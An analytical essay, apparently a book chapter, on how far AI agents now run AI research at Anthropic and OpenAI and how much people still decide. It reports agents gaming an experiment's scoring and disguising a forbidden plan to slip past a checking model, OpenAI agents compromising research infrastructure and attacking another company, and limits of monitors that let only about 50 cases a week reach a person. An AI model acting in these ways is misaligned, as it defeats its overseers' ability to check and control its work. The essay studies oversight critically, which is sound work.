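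For all ten failures, the agents' top method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods reduced the bad behaviour in nearly all comparisons using Petri, an auditing tool that runs simulated conversations designed to bring out misbehaviour. Nobody had used Petri to choose the methods, so this is good evidence that training changed the models' behaviour beyond the tests. The size of the change varied a lot, and in two comparison runs on sycophancy the full system closed only 23% and 29% of the gap.

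Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the failures. For each failure, the agents' best method beat the best human proposal, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%. But the researchers had at most eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

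Chen and colleagues also compared 30 runs in which the agents started from a human researcher's idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. A person who wants a model to stop deceiving people apparently doesn't need to know how to achieve that, provided she can say what deception is and measure it.

People still influenced the methods indirectly, through their published research. For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used an approach from earlier research that trains the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% used preference training, where the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. When Chen and colleagues left out the survey of published research, the agents closed about nine percentage points less of the gap on sycophancy, although this was a single run.

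Chen and colleagues found that agents cheated in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score. Others copied the format of the tests into their training data or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the model that checked it. One of the resubmissions reached the top three for the failure it targeted, but none of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported involved cheating. Their monitoring could have missed some cases, and they note that these agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

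In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 chose the training examples for an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Over about 60 hours it tried more than 50 sets of examples. The best set had only about 2,400 examples and brought the checkpoint to 65% on a Petri test covering all ten failures. The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72%. This is weaker evidence than the main experiment because Sonnet 5 was optimising the Petri score itself and the checkpoint had already had some safety training. People rejected any set of examples that made the model refuse more harmless requests, a useful safeguard that the developer of the household assistant forgot.

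All of this depends on somebody having noticed a failure and built a test for it. In 2025, for example, OpenAI knew about sycophancy and had written it down as a problem, but didn't test for it before release. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. For failures that nobody has seen yet, Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict them from the history of earlier models. People could use its predictions to work out what to look for, but they would still have to decide whether a predicted behaviour was a failure.

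Some safety research may also be too hard to measure in this way. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that much of it consists of vaguely defined tasks whose results people cannot easily check. On such tasks, even agents that aren't trying to deceive anyone could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither they nor their supervisors notice. Chen and colleagues accept this and limit their claim to failures that people can already measure. In their experiment, a method that didn't work got a low score within about an hour. In the research that worries Bowkis and colleagues, developers might discover a mistake only after training and releasing the next model.

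## Records from working laboratories: logs, ratings and interviews on who decides

Chen and colleagues knew who made each choice because they had designed the experiment and kept its logs. Companies that build the largest models make far more choices, spread over many months and hundreds of people, and until 2026 outsiders mostly had to guess which ones were left to AI. Anthropic and OpenAI have since published figures on how much their models contribute. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), notes that evidence on this subject depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Both companies also sell the models they are measuring, so a high figure is an advertisement as well as a warning.

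### Sixty research tasks

Economists usually track automation by dividing jobs into tasks. Their standard source, O\*NET, covers about 1,000 American occupations, but its closest entry to an AI researcher is too broad to be useful for this. The first task listed is solving problems that involve computer hardware and software, which describes almost everything an AI researcher does. Epoch AI therefore made its own list of more than sixty tasks in June 2026, based on earlier studies and brainstorming by its staff. They split a task whenever AI would plausibly take over its parts at very different times, and they tried to be most precise about work that needs taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a training recipe.

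OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) summarises the six phases to which the tasks belong. People or agents *decide* what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources. They *design* ideas and specifications, *build* code and data sets, *run* training and evaluations, *analyse* the results, and *communicate* findings and decisions. Choosing the household assistant's purpose belongs to the first phase, and choosing between run 143 and run 87 more or less does too. The search that produced both runs belongs to the fourth.

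Epoch AI also gave each task an automation level from 0 to 5. The right-hand column below applies the levels to the invented task of finding out why an assistant refuses harmless questions.

| Level | Epoch AI's term | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | An engineer reads the refusals herself |
| 1 | Marginal | AI polishes her write-up |
| 2 | Assists | AI sorts the refusals into groups, and she checks every group |
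| 3 | Collaborates | AI runs the tests she asks for, and she decides what to test next |
| 4 | Leads | She asks for an explanation and a repair. AI chooses the tests, and she approves the result |
| 5 | Autonomous | AI does all of it, and she has little or nothing to do |

The step from level 3 to level 4 matters most for where intention lies. At level 3, the engineer's purpose explains each test. At level 4, her purpose still leads to the testing, but it doesn't explain why these particular tests were run.

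Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective and asks AI researchers to correct the list. It also acknowledges that future systems might make progress in ways that look nothing like current research. For example, an agent that can pass its results directly to other agents may never need to write a summary memo, so a list that includes memo-writing would then include a task that nobody does.

### A quarter of the work at Anthropic

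Anthropic adopted these levels for its R&D Automation Index. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. Subtracting the share Claude led leaves roughly two thirds at level 3, where a person still directs the work closely.

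*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, explains how Anthropic built the index. The company sampled its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July and extracted about 15,000 model-development tasks. It arranged them in a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them in the finest tier. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the levels.

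Claude was therefore rating work done by Claude models. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method that other companies could follow. Claude might rate such work too generously, but I would worry at least as much about the records. An agent's work leaves a complete transcript, while two researchers who agree over lunch to drop a project may leave no trace. Even a fair judge who read only the documents would then give AI too much credit.

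The direction of the change is much clearer than its size. The jump from under 1% to 26% probably makes the change look more sudden than it was. If many tasks were just below level 4 in February, a modest improvement could have raised them all to level 4 by August.

A bigger difficulty is that some tasks affect a model far more than others. If the makers of the household assistant divided their work into 100 tasks and let AI lead all of them except writing the metric, AI would lead 99% of the work, but people would still decide whether refusing to discuss wasps' nests lowers a run's score. How a company divides its computing power is a similar choice. In one week of July, Anthropic devoted about 6% of its R&D computing to safety work, which the company regards as a conservative estimate, according to Business Today. Changing that share to 3% or 12% would be one decision among thousands, but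 it could change what every later model is like.

None of the kinds of work that Anthropic measured reached level 5. Under Epoch AI's wording, a task could reach that level even if a person had asked for it. Anthropic's wording, as Mint gives it, is stricter because it requires an AI system to identify the problem, work out what needs doing, develop and test a solution, and deploy it. By that standard, people still contributed something to every kind of work measured, though in some cases it may have been only a request or a signature.

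### Fifty cases a week

Someone who approves work at level 4 corrects a problem only if she sees it. Anthropic has released figures that help estimate how much people see. On its busiest internal platform, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August. An automatic monitor checks each action beforehand and can block it. Over the month the agents made more than a billion decisions, and the monitor blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000.

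A second monitor reads what agents have already done. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious go to a person. August has 4.4 weeks, so about 220 cases reached people that month:

$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000{,}000 \text{ decisions}}{50 \times 31/7 \text{ cases}} \approx 4.5 \text{ million decisions per case}$$

Nobody could close this gap by working harder, because judging August's decisions at one per second, day and night, would take a person almost 32 years.

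People could still have been in control at this ratio, just as a bank can control payments without reading every one, if the automated review passed on the right cases. But the reviewer receives only 50 cases a week, however many need her attention. Suppose that 200 of the week's 100,000 flagged transcripts contained something a person would want to stop. Even with a perfect ranking, she would see only 50 of them, and what happened to the other 150 would depend on the machines. If the number of agents doubled and the number of human reviewers stayed the same, her share would fall again.

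Most human attention also goes into the work and doesn't appear in these figures. Researchers write requests, read results and talk to the models they have trained. This attention matters because the monitors look for a different kind of trouble. Mint describes them as a defence against immediate threats and against harmful behaviour that builds up gradually across many agents. An agent that faithfully trains an assistant on a carelessly chosen metric poses no such threat, so a monitor would have no reason to interrupt it. The developer would have to notice the fault during her ordinary work, as Hugging Face's engineers did when their model failed to talk like a pirate.

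Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, and that human review of this code has become a bottleneck. An automated Claude reviewer now reads each proposed change, so one copy of Claude often checks the work of another before any engineer looks at it. Anthropic tested the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the company's website.

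### What OpenAI's researchers hand over

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for each workday of human labour. Before June, it had used fewer agent-workdays than human workdays.

Use varied widely around the average. The median researcher used a little over $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, while the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000. Counting hours also doesn't show who chose what, because an agent may watch a training run all night and decide nothing more important than whether to restart a crashed machine.

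OpenAI used Epoch AI's categories to sort the text its agents wrote. Every category grew between January and August. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January, and technical help and run monitoring later grew notably. High-level planning remained a very small share of the text.

That last result doesn't show that agents do little of the planning, because planning would look tiny by this measure even if agents did all of it. "Drop the larger model and fix the refusal test" is a nine-word plan, and the code that carries it out might run to thousands of lines. OpenAI states separately that people choose what it researches, judge which ideas and findings deserve more work, and make the decisions about scaling up, pausing or releasing a system. This is more relevant, but it is the company's description of itself, not a measurement. The description also fits both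 a researcher who picks one of five ideas suggested by an agent and one who comes up with the idea alone, since both judge which idea to pursue.

OpenAI's figures on interventions are closer to direct observation of people at work. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. OpenAI doesn't break these interventions down by what people did. Safdar and Saadeldin's nine interventions included telling the agent to stop checking a job queue and telling it to look for bolder ideas, which a simple count would treat as equal. The figure also leaves out failed tasks, including any failures that intervention could have prevented.

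At Anthropic, staff have been correcting, redirecting and taking over from Claude less and less for a year, even on the most open-ended problems. Improvement in Claude is the obvious explanation, and less careful checking by staff is another. The company's measure of success can't fully separate the two. A copy of Claude counts a session as successful if the agent clearly did what the user wanted and needed no corrections. On open-ended problems, the success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%. An engineer who made fewer corrections because she had become more trusting would have raised that rate slightly.

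Agents are also replacing some conversations between colleagues. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, one team stopped holding its sessions, and posts in a main help channel declined. A colleague who helps to fix a script sometimes asks what the experiment is for, which an agent told only to fix the script may not do. An Anthropic employee quoted in *When AI builds itself* makes a similar complaint, that small favours used to create "a little mutual awareness". If agents don't ask such questions, researchers have lost some of the correction that used to happen by accident, and none of the published measures would show the loss.

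### Who picks the better next step?

Choosing the next experiment is one of the decisions that people might be expected to keep longest. Anthropic tested how well its models make this choice, using real sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. In each session, the company found a moment when the researcher took a detour that set the work back. It showed various models everything up to that moment and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then compared each model's suggestion with what the researcher had done.

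Across 129 such moments, Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, made the better suggestion 51% of the time. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. The sample is small enough that each percentage has a margin of error of eight or nine points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

These moments weren't typical, because Anthropic picked ones where the researcher had gone wrong, and the company says the comparison isn't like-for-like. As a check, it repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong. In those cases, the models' suggestions were better than the researcher's move only about 20% of the time.

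We can put the two results together. Let *p* be the share of moments at which the researcher takes a poor step, and pretend that all the others are strong ones. If the 20% figure applies to Mythos Preview, the model does better at a random moment with probability

$$0.64\,p + 0.20\,(1-p)$$

If researchers go wrong one time in five, this is about 0.29. It reaches one half only when *p* is 0.68, meaning that Anthropic's researchers go wrong about two times in three. The calculation is a little unfair to the model, because a suggestion that only equals the researcher's good decision doesn't count as better, so two equally good decision-makers who always agreed would each score zero.

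The judge's hindsight creates another problem. The judge had information about how the researcher's step turned out, but nobody had tried the model's step. A plausible but untested suggestion can easily look better than a step known to have wasted time.

Within those limits, the improvement between the two models is the most useful finding, because both were assessed on the same moments by the same kind of judge. The improvement is in choosing how to pursue a goal. The researcher had already decided that the crashing run was worth investigating, and in Bratman's terms the model's suggestion would fill in her plan. Anthropic itself says that people are still better at choosing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. But deciding when to abandon an approach is also a next-step decision, and it is hard to separate from the others.

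### When OpenAI restricted its own research

OpenAI's records from the summer of 2026 describe people interrupting the work, so they are better evidence of whether people can interrupt it than the ratings and sessions, which describe work that is going well.

On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down its model-training service, then restored it with much tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Fortune (2026) connects the pause with an attack that OpenAI's agents had launched on Hugging Face. Computing for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams reorganized their work. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the continuing experiments on Astra-class models, measured by share of processors, tested the new safety and security measures.

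On 7 August, preliminary evidence that Astra might have critical abilities in cyberattack led OpenAI to require more secure environments for that model in particular. Over the next week, the processors allocated to Astra-class work fell by a further 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the decline. These three numbers also determine how large each part was. If *a* is Astra's share before the restriction, then

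$$0.172\,(1-a) = 0.85 \times 0.592\,a, \qquad a \approx 0.255$$

| Of every 100 processors | Before | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 25.5 | 10.4 |
| Other models | 74.5 | 87.3 |
| Total | 100 | 97.7 |

People had cut one kind of work by more than half, and the total went down by about 2%.

One could read this as a system holding to its goal. Kenton and colleagues' causal test checks whether a system changes what it does when its actions have different effects. Astra experiments had become slower and more troublesome, and the composite moved its resources elsewhere. In a diagram with only two variables, processor allocation and research progress, the laboratory looks like an agent that worked around an obstacle.

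Similarly, when a road closes, drivers take other streets, and the number of cars crossing the town hardly changes. Nobody has to plan this, because each driver wants to get to work. OpenAI gives the same kind of explanation, citing anecdotal reports of researchers who found other uses for computing that they could no longer spend on Astra. It adds that such computing stays valuable and will naturally be put to another use. Any team with postponed experiments and suddenly idle processors would start running those experiments.

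The comparison with traffic is imperfect because drivers share only the road, while OpenAI's researchers work for a company with a declared aim of building an automated AI researcher. Their separate choices may well keep the company pursuing that aim. But companies have always persisted through employees who find something useful to do when a project stalls, so this gives no reason to think that a wholly artificial system was resisting.

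To tell the explanations apart, we would need to know what the extra experiments were for and who moved the work. Teams would have been defeating the purpose of the restriction if they had tried to give a less restricted model the abilities that made Astra worrying, but only avoiding waste if they had caught up on unrelated work. The allocation figures are compatible with either. The argument for an artificial agent would be much stronger if the restriction had come into force at midnight and agents had filled the free processors with their own experiments before anybody arrived in the morning. OpenAI mentions researchers, and nothing in its account suggests that agents resisted or evaded the new rules for Astra.

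I therefore think ordinary choices are the better explanation. People ordered the restriction and carried it out, and it worked, but only on the model it named. Other models received 17% more computing than the week before, from teams that presumably had less time than usual to plan how to use it. Restricting one model would have been an almost useless way to slow the whole laboratory, and OpenAI says that discussions about the pace of AI should consider where restricted computing goes next.

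People also acted only after agents had done something alarming, and an attack on another company is hard to overlook. In April 2025, some of OpenAI's testers had sensed that an update to GPT-4o was slightly off, but the company released it. A lab that can stop dangerous work quickly may still not stop a run because the model has become sycophantic.

### Outsiders with partial access

The first account from outside the companies came in November 2026. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining research at Anthropic. Its team saw staffing figures, employee surveys and performance data for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees.

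The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's main findings. Since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models on a broad index of benchmarks had been rising about 1.9 times as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. It found that human researchers remained in control and gained speed largely by using AI as a research assistant, but it saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, summarised another of METR's conclusions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model.

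These findings deserve more trust than a company's own report, but readers can't fully check them. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's team found most informative. McCandlish accepts that this makes the work harder to check, but defends the redactions because the details would help others go faster. The headline number is also less certain than it sounds. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 times if models from other laboratories are included. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, where agents are already known to do best.

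METR also disagreed with Anthropic about the company's early warning threshold for automated research, a level of AI contribution set in advance as a sign of growing risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The threshold was meant to show people when to be more careful, and if they can't tell whether it has been crossed, they don't know when to start.

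*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes measurements that don't depend on a single company's judgement, covering both the extent of automation and people's ability to oversee it. One is the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as computers, rather than to labour. Accountants already keep the records needed to calculate it. But it wouldn't identify who decides, since a laboratory could spend nearly all its money on computers while three people made every important choice.

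### What researchers say about their own part

People who work with automated tools have long described themselves as supervisors, as the AutoML users in *Fits and Starts* did. Staff at the AI laboratories now describe their role similarly, though their tools are much more capable. One Anthropic employee, quoted in *When AI builds itself*, says that humans have the ideas and the models implement, test and evaluate them far faster than before. Another had not written any code for about five months.

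In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent said Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could have without AI. By the time of METR's visit, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said they produced around 12 times as much.

It is hard to square a twelvefold gain for each researcher with research that moves about twice as fast. Part of the answer may be that some steps don't speed up at all, such as waiting for a large training run to finish. If AI makes a share *p* of the whole process *s* times faster and leaves the rest alone, the process as a whole speeds up by

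$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

With *s* at 12 and *p* at 0.55, this comes to 2. So everyone could be right about their own work if a little under half of the process had not changed. People may also overestimate the gain. Anthropic thought the true gain in March was somewhat lower than its staff believed, and cited METR research in which developers had overrated how much AI helped them. METR had already concluded in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that one of Anthropic's staff surveys provided little evidence about risk. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, their framing was a problem, and earlier work had shown that calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get.

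Asking researchers who decides has a further problem that a larger sample wouldn't fix. If Anscombe is right that people know their own intentional actions without observing them, a researcher who says she was trying to make the model less evasive is a good authority on what she was trying to do. But she can't tell by introspection whether the reward she approved made the model less evasive, or whether the model would have turned out the same had she approved a different one.

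A researcher may be a poor judge of how much she decided. Suppose an agent proposes an experiment, explains why it is the natural next step, and asks for permission. She finds the explanation convincing and agrees. She will remember making a decision, and in a sense she did. But if any competent explanation would have convinced her, the agent's proposal determined the outcome. Approving feels much the same whether or not her judgment affects the outcome. To find out whether it does, somebody would have to mix a few deliberately bad proposals in with the good ones and count how many of the bad ones she refused.

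The figures from Anthropic and OpenAI include no such experiment. However, an Anthropic employee describes good days, when everything is automated and works better than they ever could, and days when everything breaks and they realise "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". The company chose which remarks to publish, and one bad day is weak evidence. Still, the remark suggests that a person can supervise agents for weeks, sincerely report that she is in charge, and discover how much she had been following only when something goes wrong.
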